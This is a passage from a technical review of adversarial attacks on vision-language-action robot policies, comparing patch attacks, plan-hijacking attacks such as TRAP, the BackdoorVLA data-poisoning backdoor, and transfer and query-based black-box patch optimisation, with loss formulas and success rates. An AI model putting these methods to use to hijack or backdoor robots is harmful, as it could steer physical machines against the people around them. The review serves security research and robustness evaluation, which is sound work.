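L = Σ (soft actionᵢ − farthest valueᵢ)²

summed over the chosen dimensions. Any probability that moves towards the far end lowers this loss, so the search can make progress before the most likely token changes.

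The Untargeted Position-aware Attack treats the three translations together as an arrow in space. If a is the correct movement, a′ the movement under attack and θ the angle between them, the loss is

L = α · cos θ + β / ‖a′ − a‖

where α and β set the balance between the terms. The cosine is lowest when the hand moves in exactly the opposite direction, and the fraction shrinks as the two movements grow further apart.

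In the Targeted Manipulation Attack, the attacker chooses a target value for one or more action dimensions and minimises the cross-entropy for the corresponding tokens.

Wang and colleagues optimised their patches on the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO-Long, then tested them on the versions for all four LIBERO suites, with 500 rollouts per suite. The robot failed in 23.5% of rollouts on average without a patch and in 28.3% with a random patch. The action discrepancy attack raised the average failure rate to 100% when aimed at the three translations, and the position-aware attack raised it to 89.7%.

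The classifier baseline reached 99.5%, so on task failures alone the special objectives gained almost nothing. The difference was in the size of the errors. When the attack aimed at the first translation, the baseline moved the action by 14.1% of the greatest possible distance and the action discrepancy attack by 21.0%. The advantage also became visible in a harder test, where the researchers optimised patches on the original OpenVLA with recordings of a real arm, then tried them on the fine-tuned versions in the simulator. The baseline now caused at most 78.8% failures, while the action discrepancy attack still reached 100%. (In trials on a physical robot, it caused 43%.)

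The main test of the targeted attack used a target of zero. The table shows the share of simulated rollouts that failed, averaged over the four suites.

| Dimension the patch aimed to set to zero | Patch optimised on simulated data | Patch optimised on real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| First translation | 99.5% | 68.7% |
| Second translation | 99.8% | 84.2% |
| Third translation | 99.3% | 51.0% |
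| First rotation | 67.6% | 58.6% |
| Second rotation | 98.2% | 68.8% |
| Third rotation | 93.2% | 51.2% |
| Gripper | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| All three translations | 100% | 86.6% |
| No patch | 23.5% | 23.5% |

On LIBERO-Object, only 37.4% of rollouts failed when the patch prevented the first rotation. This is because, as Wang and colleagues show, a robot picking up a bowl does not need to turn its hand about that axis, so preventing the turn changes nothing important.

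Larger patches brought the output closer to the target and caused more failures. Some of the patterns looked like the joints of a robot arm. The researchers suspect that OpenVLA responds strongly to anything in the picture that resembles a robot because it trained on a few robots seen from similar viewpoints.

Other models were harder to attack. When Li and colleagues repeated the targeted attack, the failure rate was 100% for OpenVLA, 54.7% for SpatialVLA (another token-based model) and 24.8% for π0-fast (a variant of π0 that compresses its actions into tokens). They attribute OpenVLA's weakness to its simple binning, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they also class SpatialVLA among the models that use bins.

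### Task failure and target match

Wang and colleagues' results for the targeted attack are task failure rates, so they do not show that the attacker controlled the robot. A target match rate would show it. For a single movement dimension, it can be written as

target match rate = steps at which |aⱼ − a\*ⱼ| is within a stated tolerance / all steps

where aⱼ is the robot's action in the chosen dimension and a\*ⱼ the attacker's value. If the attacker wants a result, such as a particular object in a particular place, the match rate counts rollouts instead of steps. Like the failure rate, it needs a baseline, since a policy that nobody is attacking sometimes happens to do what the attacker wants.

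The attack that aimed to set all three translations to zero caused a 100% failure rate, but so did the untargeted attack, so this rate does not show that the arms stood still. The failure rate can also miss a successful targeted attack, because a patch could hold the first rotation at exactly zero in every frame and the robot would still pick up the bowl.

For attacks meant to freeze the robot, Li and colleagues counted the trials in which the arm stayed still throughout. An image attack called FreezeVLA kept the arm still in 95.4% of trials with OpenVLA. But when they repeated Wang's attack, they counted only task failures, so their results don't show whether those arms froze.

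In their supplement, Wang and colleagues also targeted values of ±0.5 and ±1 in the first translation and reported the average distance between the predicted action and the target, which is closer to a match rate. For patches optimised on simulated data, this distance was between 0.049 and 0.132, or roughly 6 to 17 bins. This is good evidence that the patch moved the output towards a value the attacker had picked.

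It doesn't show that the patch controlled the robot for whole rollouts. With a target of +1, the robot failed in 78.4% of rollouts and finished the task in the other 21.6%. An arm moving at full speed in one direction at every step could hardly have finished the task, so the patch must have lost its effect for at least part of those successful rollouts.

A failure can even look deliberate when the attacker did not choose it. Tae and Lee optimised their patch only to make the robot's behaviour differ from normal. In five rollouts that they examined closely, the patch made the gripper close within the first seven control steps, before the arm was near anything, instead of at around step 46. The arm then moved about 40 cm on average but came no closer than 18.6 cm to the object. Across all their tests on π0, the patch changed the action by an average of only 8.5% of the greatest possible distance,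 which was enough to make nearly every task fail.

Dai and colleagues measured failure and steering separately. At every step, they also computed the action the policy would take with the ordinary object in view, using the same simulator state and, for π0.5, the same starting noise. The robot executed only the action computed with the adversarial texture in view. The difference between the two actions shows the texture's effect at that step, without the drift that builds up over a rollout. The target was +1 in the vertical direction, which is full speed upwards. The last two columns of the table give the share of steps at which the action shifted upwards by at least 0.01.

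| Policy, suite and painted object | Success without attack | Success under attack | Average upward shift | Steps shifted up, optimised texture | Steps shifted up, random texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial, plate | 84% | 53% | 0.030 | 37.6% | 27.4% |
| OpenVLA, Spatial, bowl | 84% | 25% | −0.024 | 33.3% | 30.3% |
| OpenVLA, Goal, plate | 80% | 58% | 0.019 | 33.8% | 27.6% |
| OpenVLA, Goal, bowl | 80% | 29% | 0.025 | 32.5% | 28.0% |
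| π0.5, Spatial, plate | 99% | 33% | 0.106 | 61.0% | 44.0% |
| π0.5, Spatial, bowl | 99% | 40% | 0.179 | 65.5% | 42.6% |
| π0.5, Goal, plate | 97% | 77% | 0.066 | 49.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, Goal, bowl | 97% | 72% | 0.049 | 44.7% | 29.6% |

The bowl that did the most damage to OpenVLA shifted the model's actions slightly downwards on average, the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The textures did steer π0.5's arm, but the largest average shift was 0.179 towards a target of 1. In one rollout that Dai and colleagues trace, the arm alternated between rising under the attack and descending to correct itself, and eventually failed the task. A shift of 0.01 is also little more than one OpenVLA action bin, so the last two columns show a tendency rather than how often the model produced the chosen action.

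Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA behaves this way because changing one token may disrupt those that follow, and because the model performs poorly with unfamiliar surfaces in general. The random texture supports the second explanation, since it cut OpenVLA's success with the Spatial bowl from 77% to 53% and π0.5's only from 99% to 98%. The first explanation is plausible but untested. Both are hard to reconcile with Wang's finding that OpenVLA's output came close to a chosen value, although a flat patch at a fixed place in the image is easier to optimise than a texture on an object that moves and turns.

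Backdoor research shows the same discrepancy. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), earlier backdoors stopped the original task in up to about 84% of simulated trials but reached the attacker's goal in at most 15.5%. The paper's own method reached it in 78.2%. Some recent work on run-time attacks also applies stricter tests. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a separate precision score for the target action, and *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the robot fails its own task and reaches the attacker's target.

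How far an attacker can steer the robot also depends on the chosen action. Dai and colleagues attacked π0.5 with the painted plate on LIBERO-Spatial, trying both directions along each axis. Upwards was the most effective target. Horizontal targets produced average shifts of 0.038 to 0.056 and left the robot succeeding in 38% to 68% of rollouts. The downward target produced a shift of only 0.027, and the robot still succeeded in 91% of rollouts. They attribute the difference to an upward pull taking the gripper away from the object, while a downward push often agrees with what the arm was about to do. The arm was already descending for much of the task, which may also have left less room to push it further. Downward motion is the most dangerous direction for a person whose hand is under the gripper, and the attack influenced it least, though this was only one policy and one object.

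## Steering a whole trajectory

Most of the searches described so far look for an input that elicits one chosen action in every frame. Over a whole rollout, the policy often corrects part of the resulting deviation, because it has learned from demonstrations to move the hand towards the object from a range of positions.

A small calculation shows how much this correction can limit an attack. Suppose the hand is x cm off its path, the policy removes a fifth of the error at each step, and a patch adds 1 cm at each step:

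x ← x − 0.2x + 1

The hand drifts until the correction equals the push, which happens at 5 cm, and stays there however long the patch remains in view. Dai and colleagues saw an arm alternately rise and descend, possibly because of a similar balance. A real policy may stop correcting once the hand is far from anything in its training data. The error can then keep growing, but not necessarily towards the place the attacker chose. To steer the robot to a chosen place, the attacker needs an input whose effect depends on where the robot is.

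### The attacker's decision problem

Reinforcement learning offers a way to find such inputs. Let s be the true state of the robot and its surroundings. The attacker shows the policy π a false observation ŝ, which must stay within some permitted distance of the true one. The policy chooses an action a that suits ŝ, but the action takes effect in s. The probability that the next state is s′ is therefore

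P(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)

where p describes how the world responds to actions. Because the policy is fixed, it is part of the attacker's environment, just as gravity and friction are. The attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the available "actions" are false observations, and can train a second network to choose them. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes this point about one of its own attacks: when the victim's policy is fixed, learning the perturbation is similar to training a policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues formalised the setting in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives their name for it, a state-adversarial Markov decision process.

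The attacker sets the goal by choosing a reward. An attacker who only wants to cause damage can reverse the sign of the victim's reward. One who wants the robot's hand to end up in a particular place can use a reward that rises as the hand approaches it. One who wants the robot to behave in a particular way can use a reward that measures how closely its actions match examples of that behaviour.

The attacker maximises its objective summed over many steps, so an action that achieves nothing now can still be worthwhile if it leads to a better position later. This lets the attacker learn when to act, which isn't possible when searching for one fixed action. However, the attacker must be able to change the input during the rollout and must learn how the victim responds.

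*Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) suggests that this learning may need little information. In its experiment, an adversary trained to divert a controller to a different goal did better when it received only the controller's actions than when it also received the controller's state. However, the adversary altered those actions directly, so the experiment shows that an attacker can plan the actions needed, but not that there is an observation that would make the controller take each one.

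### From video games to simulated robots

The first attacks of this kind aimed only to make a policy choose badly, not to steer it toward a chosen outcome. In 2017, Sandy Huang, Papernot and colleagues (*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*) perturbed the frames that policies received while playing Atari games. They computed the perturbations using the policy's own gradients or those of a separately trained policy, and the scores fell sharply.

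The same year, Lin, Hong and colleagues introduced the "enchanting attack" in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. It aims to lead the player to a state chosen in advance. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes such an attack as using a generative model to predict the next state and a planning algorithm to find the actions that lead to the target. The attacker then perturbs each frame so that the policy takes the planned action. The attack requires the policy's gradients and a good predictive model, and it reached the target state more than 70% of the time. Such games have only a handful of joystick actions, though, so the attacker needs only to make one of a few options the most likely.

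Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) moved to continuous control in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*. They recorded how simulated bodies, including a walker and a humanoid, moved in response to actions, and trained a network, called a learned dynamics model, to predict the next state. The attacker can then simulate several steps ahead, with the policy choosing each action from a perturbed observation and the model predicting the resulting state. Both networks are differentiable, so the attacker can use the gradient to calculate how changing an early observation would affect the distance from a target state several steps later. They found this more effective at driving the bodies into unsafe states than attacks without such a model. The method depends on accurate predictions, which are easier to get for a few joint angles than for camera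 images of a cluttered table.

Other researchers specified a target behaviour instead of a target state. One early method, which the 2020 survey also describes, trains a separate policy on a reward the attacker chooses, then perturbs the victim's inputs so that the victim follows that policy. According to *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin designed attacks in 2019 that make an agent consistently follow a policy the attacker wants.

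*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same two stages to do as much damage as possible. It first trains a deceptive policy to find the most damaging behaviour, then steers the victim towards it. The paper argues for choosing a target first because targeted attacks can reach a larger set of behaviours than untargeted ones. Chen and colleagues found that a fixed target stopped a block-lifting robot more reliably than a search for any error, which fits this argument, although they studied a policy trained by imitation.

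*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) presents an attack that does not need the victim's parameters. According to the paper, all earlier attacks that aimed at a chosen behaviour required full access to the victim's policy, and some relied on rules of thumb for a particular environment. The new attack starts from demonstrations of the behaviour the attacker wants, and uses imitation learning to train an adversary that alters the observations so that the victim acts like the demonstrations. The researchers report that it worked on standard reinforcement learning benchmarks.

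Yamabe and colleagues also prove that a policy's sensitivity to altered observations matters most at the start of a trajectory. This makes sense because an early deviation changes every later state. They use the result to train policies that resist such attackers.

Demonstrations can specify a behaviour that is hard to write as a reward. *RAT* (2025) uses human preferences instead. It trains an "intention policy" from people's judgements while training an adversary to make the victim behave like that policy. The researchers tested this on simulated robot tasks. They argue that lowering the victim's reward is too crude an aim where safety is concerned, because a low reward does not show which harm occurred. Task failure rates do not show this either.

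These attackers all compute a new perturbation at every step, so they need control of the sensor data. A printed patch has to steer the whole trajectory with one fixed pattern, although its effect can still vary because the policy's input also includes the rest of the scene.

### TRAP and the robot's written reasoning

Huang and colleagues, in *TRAP*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, found a way to ask less of the pattern. Some newer VLAs produce an intermediate plan before each action, and the action then depends on the plan as well as on the image and the instruction. The researchers call this plan chain-of-thought reasoning, by analogy with chatbots, though it need not be text. They attacked three such models:

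- MolmoAct draws the path the hand should follow and outputs action tokens.
- GraspVLA draws a box around the object to be grasped, adds a grasp position, and generates an action chunk by flow matching.
- InstructVLA writes the next subtask in words and also uses flow matching for its actions.

Before attacking the models, the researchers measured how much each model's actions depend on its plan. They let each model generate its plan, then hid the instruction while the model computed the action. GraspVLA's success rate fell only from 94.2% to 92.6%, while MolmoAct's fell from 50.4% to 17.4%. In a second test, they combined the plan for one task with the instruction for another, such as a plan for reaching the apple with an instruction to pick up the knife. GraspVLA carried out the planned task 94.2% of the time and never carried out the instructed one. MolmoAct completed the planned task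 in 12.9% of rollouts and the instructed one in 16.3%.

Huang and colleagues describe the plan and the instruction as competing for control. That description fits MolmoAct, and InstructVLA's movements also favoured neither the plan nor the instruction. GraspVLA followed its box rather than the instruction, so anyone who can move the box can choose what it picks up.

The patch δ has to produce the attacker's plan R\* and the actions a\* that go with it. Leaving out terms that make the patch look less suspicious, the loss is

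L = −Σₜ log p(r\*ₜ | r\*₁ … r\*ₜ₋₁, patched image, instruction) + λ · L_action

The first part is the same cross-entropy used for action tokens, applied to each symbol r\*ₜ of the plan. L_action is also a cross-entropy if the model outputs tokens. Otherwise, it is the squared distance between the path the robot would follow and the path the attacker chose. λ sets the balance between the two parts.

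Huang and colleagues took their targets from the model itself. For each pair of objects, they recorded the robot's plans and actions when it was asked for each one. They then searched for a patch that made the robot respond to the request for the first object with the plans and actions recorded for the second. The attacker doesn't have to work out the joint movements for picking up a knife, because the policy already produces them. The target also changes as the arm approaches, descends and grasps, which avoids the main weakness of searching for one constant action.

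### Results in simulation

Huang and colleagues tested each model on five pairs of tasks. In most pairs, the two tasks differed in which object the robot should pick up. They optimised one patch for each task on 25 arrangements of the objects and also tested it on ten new ones. In one of the two simulators, they added at least one extra object to each scene so that a patch could not succeed merely by sending the arm to some wrong object. A rollout counted as a success only if the robot completed the attacker's task. The figures below are therefore target match rates, unlike most of the percentages in earlier work on VLAs.

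| What the patch was optimised for | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Actions only | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| Plan only | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% | 40.9% |
| Plan and actions | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% | 52.5% |
| Plan and actions, new arrangements | 48.0% | 31.6% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

The row for actions only represents the earlier style of attack, such as Wang and colleagues' targeted loss. This attack almost never achieved the attacker's task, and it did worst on GraspVLA, as expected from the test with mismatched plans. Attacking the plan alone worked well on two models but failed on InstructVLA. The patch made InstructVLA write the attacker's subtask, but the arm then tended to repeat the same movement, so a monitor that read only the written plan would have overestimated the attack's success.

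Huang and colleagues also scored how closely the robot's path T followed the target path A compared with the path B that the user's instruction would have produced:

score = (sim(T, A) − sim(T, B)) / (sim(T, A) + sim(T, B))

The similarity measure, dynamic time warping, can match paths that have the same shape but different speeds. The score ranges from −1 for the user's path to +1 for the attacker's. A score near zero is ambiguous because a robot could get it by going halfway between the two objects or by going nowhere near either.

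The full attack scored 0.33 on average. On new arrangements the average fell to 0.24, and MolmoAct's score fell from 0.39 to 0.18, although the success rates hardly changed. The researchers emphasise the success rates and conclude that the patches do not depend on the layout. The lower scores, however, suggest that the robot reached the attacker's goal about as often but less directly.

The size of the patch affected what kind of result the attack produced and how often. With a small patch, MolmoAct mostly followed the user. With a somewhat larger one, the robot hardly moved, and it did what the attacker wanted only when the patch was larger still. Some robots that freeze under attack may therefore do so because an attempt to redirect them failed.

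The attacker also needs to know roughly what the user will ask for. On the task where the patch had worked best, rewording the user's request lowered its success rate only from 72.0% to 70.6% of rollouts on MolmoAct, but from 67.4% to 25.1% on InstructVLA, perhaps because InstructVLA's plan consists of words.

A single patch meant to override many requests did much worse. When the requests named objects in the scene, it achieved the attacker's task in 0.7% of cases with MolmoAct, 6.0% with GraspVLA and 25.0% with InstructVLA. It did better when the requests had nothing to do with the scene, reaching 65.0% with InstructVLA, but real users seldom ask for objects that aren't there. Patches also lost most of their effect on closely related versions of the same model. Their success rate dropped from 48.1% to 18.4% for MolmoAct and from 33.1% to 9.2% for InstructVLA.

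### The printed patch

In the physical test, Huang and colleagues ran GraspVLA on a Franka arm, asked it to pick up a carrot and tried to make it pick up a knife instead. With the printed patch lying uncovered on the table, the plan switched to the attacker's target at least once in 13 of 15 trials. The robot picked up the knife in 5 of them.

The gap between 13 and 5 arises because GraspVLA redraws its box as the arm moves, so the patch has to work repeatedly. If the patch had an independent 90% chance of controlling each of ten decisions, it would control all ten only 35% of the time. Real decisions aren't independent, but the calculation shows why an input that nearly always works on a single image can still fail on most rollouts.

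The researchers give two reasons for the failures. Large arm movements changed the view so much that it no longer resembled the images used in the search, and the random starting noise in flow matching made the output less predictable. The patch also sometimes attracted the box, so the robot reached for the pattern instead of the knife. The search may have given the patch some of the knife's colours and textures.

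In a second set-up, the patch served as a tablecloth with objects standing on it. The robot picked up the knife in 19 of 50 trials with one version of the patch and in 17 of 50 with another that looked more like an ordinary picture. Random noise rarely led GraspVLA to the attacker's object in simulation, so these successes are unlikely to be accidents. They are a little surprising, though, because covering a tenth of the simulated patch at its centre had reduced the attack's success rate against GraspVLA to zero. The tablecloth was much larger than the first printed patch, which may have helped. The experiments don't show which set-up works better, because the first had 15 trials and its result is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 62%.

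All the physical trials end when the robot has picked something up. The paper's opening example, handing a knife to a person, would take a longer sequence of actions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only short pick-and-place tasks because current open models of this type struggle with longer ones.

### Whether TRAP came first

Huang and colleagues call their method the first targeted behaviour-hijacking attack on VLAs that use chain-of-thought reasoning. That claim is narrow enough to be plausible, but it would be wrong about learned controllers in general, since Lin and colleagues were steering game-playing policies to chosen states nine years earlier. Wang and colleagues had also already optimised patches to push VLAs towards chosen action values. *TRAP* uses their attack as an example of its baseline for targeted actions, but elsewhere lists the same work among the untargeted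 attacks.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a target. A value such as "full speed along the first axis" is a target because the attacker picks it beforehand, but it is not an outcome. Huang and colleagues' contribution is to choose the outcome and confirm that the robot produced it. They understate what Wang and colleagues had done when they contrast their own work with "existing untargeted perturbations", but the 5.5% in the table is fair evidence that choosing action values was not enough to choose the object.

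### Planted sequences

*AttackVLA*, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, compares run-time inputs with backdoors on the same simulated tasks. For their own backdoor, BackdoorVLA, they altered 4% of the training demonstrations. Each altered demonstration had an extra object in the scene, an extra word in the instruction, and actions from a different task. The trained policy performed that other task whenever the object and the word both appeared. A trial counted as a success only if the robot reproduced the planted sequence of actions.

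The average success rate was 75.4% for OpenVLA, 51.6% for SpatialVLA and 48.2% for π0-fast. Across the three models, it was over 75% on LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Spatial but only 28.1% on LIBERO-Long, whose tasks have several steps, so even an attacker who controls part of the training data has trouble with long sequences. Li and colleagues attribute the low rate on LIBERO-Long to the small number of demonstrations for such varied tasks.

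A backdoor triggered only by the word in the instruction succeeded in 66.7% of trials, compared with 46.2% for one triggered only by the object and 58.4% for one triggered by the combination. The object-only rate is the relevant one to compare with a patch, because someone who leaves an object on a table can't edit the instruction. It is somewhat below the 52.5% that Huang and colleagues report for a patch on untampered models, but the two teams used different models, tasks and tests of success, so the difference doesn't show that patches work better.

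*TRAP* weakens Li and colleagues' case for backdoors, which rests on teaching the policy something new. In their simulated tests, the planted sequence always came from the benchmark's own demonstrations, the kind of behaviour that honest training teaches anyway. *TRAP* shows that a patch can sometimes trigger such behaviour without access to the training data. Backdoors should still have the advantage for a movement that nobody would demonstrate honestly, such as a swing at head height, though these experiments don't test that.

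On a physical Franka arm running π0-fast, BackdoorVLA produced the planted action sequence, such as putting fried chicken on a plate instead of in a bin, in 50% of trials. Without the trigger, the same policies completed their normal task only 60% of the time. Li and colleagues also printed Wang's targeted patch and report a 42.5% task failure rate with it. Much of that may be ordinary failure, since the backdoored policies failed 40% of the time without the trigger.

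A third attack tested on the arm was TabVLA, an earlier backdoor that opens the gripper when its trigger appears. In one example, the robot let go of the chicken halfway through the task. An attacker can control when the gripper opens by choosing when to show the trigger. TabVLA worked in 20% of the physical trials, compared with about 94% in simulation.

### Which targets attackers have reached

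Holding still is the easiest target, because the attacker wants the same output in every state and the camera image barely changes while the arm is motionless. In Li and colleagues' simulated trials, the image attack FreezeVLA froze the arm nearly always with OpenVLA, in 73.3% of trials with SpatialVLA and in 59.8% with π0-fast. Ordinary projected gradient descent froze it in 17.0%, 20.1% and 2.5% of trials, respectively. RoboGCG, which adds optimised text to the instruction, froze OpenVLA in 79.1% of trials but SpatialVLA in only 6.9% and π0-fast in none, so an attack's success on OpenVLA is weak evidence that it will work on other models.

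Forcing constant motion is harder because the scene changes as the arm moves. Wang and colleagues' patches did not always keep OpenVLA at a chosen speed for a whole rollout, and Dai and colleagues' painted objects only made π0.5 tend to move upward.

Adversarial patches have controlled which object a robot grasps in short tasks, on models that produce a plan. They succeeded in about half of the simulated rollouts and roughly a third of the physical ones. The closed loop can help the attacker here, because once the wrong object is in the plan, the policy's own corrections guide the hand towards it instead of counteracting the patch.

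The best evidence for steering a full sequence of several steps comes from backdoors, but even these succeeded in little more than a quarter of trials on the longest tasks. Neither Huang's patches nor the run-time attacks that Li and colleagues repeated made a robot carry out a long sequence or release an object at a chosen moment. The adversaries in the reinforcement learning work could in principle do both, but they rely on changing the policy's observations at every step.

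## Limited access to the policy and printed patches

In most experiments so far, the attackers had the victim model's parameters, so they could compute its gradients. But a company that adapts a public model to its own robots can keep the adapted version private. An attacker without that version must either transfer an attack from a similar model or query the victim model itself. In both cases, the patch must still work when it is printed and viewed through a real camera.

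### Disturbing features that models share

A patch optimised to change one model's actions often has little effect on another. Wang and colleagues report in their supplement that they pasted patches made for OpenVLA into the images given to LLaRA, another VLA. At four levels of task difficulty, the most damaging patch raised LLaRA's failure rate by 6 to 15 percentage points. The comparison did not include an unoptimised patch.

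*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, describes an attack on an earlier stage of the computation. The attack, UPA-RFAS, targets the features, which are the vectors that a VLA's vision encoder and projector pass to its language model. Two policies may have similar features for the same image even if they produce actions in different ways. To check this, the researchers fitted a linear map from one model's features to another's, which accounted for about 65% of the variation. UPA-RFAS therefore has no target action and optimises a patch to move the substitute model's features as far as possible from their values for the unpatched image.

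Suppose the victim's features are the substitute's features multiplied by a matrix A, plus a remainder. If the patch moves the substitute's features by Δz, it moves the victim's features by some Δg with

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min(A) · ‖Δz‖ − ε

where σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a change in any direction, and ε limits how much the remainder can change. A large enough disturbance in the substitute must then disturb the victim too.

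This guarantee disappears if the victim's features ignore even one direction of change in the substitute's features, because σ_min(A) is then zero and the victim's features need not move. Lu and colleagues describe the structure that the models share as low-dimensional, which suggests that there are many such directions. Even if the victim's features do move, the action need not change. The inequality gives a reason to expect transfer, but only experiments can measure how much occurs.

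The full attack has three more components. The first adds a faint perturbation that counteracts the patch during optimisation, so that the patch has to work despite it. The second draws the language model's attention towards the patch, and the third makes the patch's features resemble those of words for robot actions and directions. None of the three made much difference. With fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA, the robot succeeded in 61.5% of rollouts under the full attack, and in 62.25% to 63.5% when the researchers removed any one of the three. With 400 rollouts per condition, gaps that small could be chance. Removing the feature displacement raised the success rate to 85.75%.

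The table gives success rates in LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT is the version of OpenVLA that outputs real numbers in chunks.

| Victim and data used to make the patch | No patch | Strongest of Wang's objectives | UPA-RFAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites, simulated data | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites, real recordings | 98.25% | 65.0% | 40.25% |
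| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite, simulated data | 97.0% | 60.75% | 43.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite, real recordings | 97.0% | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| π0, simulated data | 92.0% | 88.5% | 86.0% |
| π0, real recordings | 92.0% | 89.0% | 83.5% |

The attack works well on OpenVLA-OFT, which its developers built from OpenVLA, the model used as the substitute. Keeping a fine-tuned model private therefore gives a company limited protection if the base model is public. Against π0, which has a different architecture and different training data, the success rate fell by only 6 to 8.5 points. The transfer tests did not include an unoptimised patch for comparison, so even that small drop may have little to do with the optimisation.

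### Comparing with an ordinary patch

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu and colleagues report much stronger transfer between different designs. Their Object-Associated Patch Attack (OAPA) also displaces internal features, but it targets the last features before the policy computes its actions, where a disturbance is more likely to change the movement. They optimised the patch on FastWAM, a world action model, using only tasks from LIBERO-Long. The patch is a 25 cm square placed on the table under an object the robot has to move.

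They made two versions with different measures of distance between features. The table shows success rates for the version that measures the angle between features, and for a patch of random colours in the same position. Each success rate is based on 400 rollouts. The last column is the drop caused by the random patch divided by the drop caused by the optimised one.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Share of the drop also seen with the random patch |
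|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (white-box) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% | 53% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 36.75% | 11% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.75% | 21% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 19% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 26.0% | 25% |

The attacks on FastWAM and LaWAM each lowered the success rate by a little over 60 points, but comparison with a random patch shows that optimising the colours contributed more on LaWAM. Optimisation added more than 55 points there and only 30 on FastWAM, where the random patch alone lowered the success rate by 33 points.

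Oddly, optimisation added least on the model the researchers optimised against. One reason is that this model already succeeded less often with the random patch, so there was less success left to remove. In LIBERO-Spatial, however, FastWAM succeeded in 55% of rollouts with the random patch and in 58% and 49% with the two optimised versions. With 100 rollouts each, these differences are too small to show that optimisation helped in that suite.

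The patch's position also mattered. When the same optimised patch lay at one of three fixed places on the table instead of under the object, FastWAM succeeded in 73% to 86% of rollouts, more often than with a random patch under the object. Position therefore affected this policy more than the patch's pattern did. LaWAM performed fairly well with an optimised patch elsewhere on the table (81% to 91%) and with a random patch under the object. It failed often only when an optimised patch lay under the object.

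In these tests, a random patch under the object cut π0's success rate by almost 17 points, about two to three times the drop that Lu and colleagues found with an optimised patch, although theirs was elsewhere in the image. When Liu and colleagues adapted UPA-RFAS to FastWAM and put the resulting patch under the object, π0's success rate fell to 49%. The choice of substitute and the patch's size and position may explain π0's apparent resistance in the earlier result better than anything about π0 itself.

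### Choosing which object the robot fails to handle

The attacker can move the OAPA patch to another object without optimising it again. To test this, Liu and colleagues used six LIBERO-Long tasks in which the robot has to handle two movable objects, and put the patch under the second object. Across five policies, the robot completed the whole task in 10 of 300 rollouts with one version of the patch and 7 of 300 with the other. In 87% and 90% of the failed rollouts, it had handled the first object correctly. In the videos, most failures happened while the robot was dealing with the second object.

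The attacker can choose the object but not the action, because the loss function does not include a target action. The arm might miss the object, drop it or stop. An attacker could use this method to keep a particular package on a shelf, but not to make the robot throw it.

It is also unclear how much of the selectivity comes from the optimised colours. The relocation test had no random patch for comparison, and any distracting pattern under an object might interfere mainly with grasping that object. Four rival patches in the same position also reduced task success rates to between 11% and 47%. The order of the steps may also contribute, because a robot that fails late in a task will usually have finished the first step. A useful check would be to put the patch under the first object and count how often the robot still handles the second.

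### Learning from the actions a policy returns

An attacker who can't compute a gradient can estimate one. They make K random changes to the patch, submit images containing each version, and measure how far the returned actions are from the target. In simplified form, the estimate is

g = (1/K) · Σ (Lₖ − b) · εₖ

where εₖ is the k-th random change, Lₖ is the loss it produced, and b is a reference value such as the average loss. Changes that made the action worse count positively and changes that improved it count negatively, so the attacker moves the patch in the direction opposite to g.

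The estimate is poor if the patch has many more adjustable values than the attacker has queries. For a loss that changes linearly with d values, the alignment between the estimate and the true gradient is about

√(K / (K + d))

on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values, so 128 queries would give an alignment of 0.13 and 2,048 would give 0.46. Action tokens create another difficulty. A small change to the patch often leaves the most likely token the same, so the robot returns the same action and the attacker learns nothing from the query.

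DURA, the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, limits its search to patches that resemble natural pictures. It adds noise to an ordinary picture, then uses a pretrained image generator to remove the noise in steps. After each step, it adjusts the picture slightly to move the robot's action closer to the target. The attacker computes this adjustment from the gradient if the policy's parameters are available. Otherwise, the attacker makes random changes to the generator's compressed version of the picture, rather than to its pixels, and estimates the adjustment from the actions the policy returns. On six automatic measures of image quality, DURA's patches were closer to the unaltered scene than patches from earlier attacks, but the tests did not measure whether people noticed anything.

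By default, the attack makes 2,048 queries for each of 100 updates, or 204,800 queries per patch. At OpenVLA's usual speed of about six actions per second, that would take more than nine hours. The attack tries each candidate patch on a batch of images, so the number of separate predictions could be higher. In a test with fewer queries, the task failure rate fell from 100% with 2,048 queries per update to 49% with 128.

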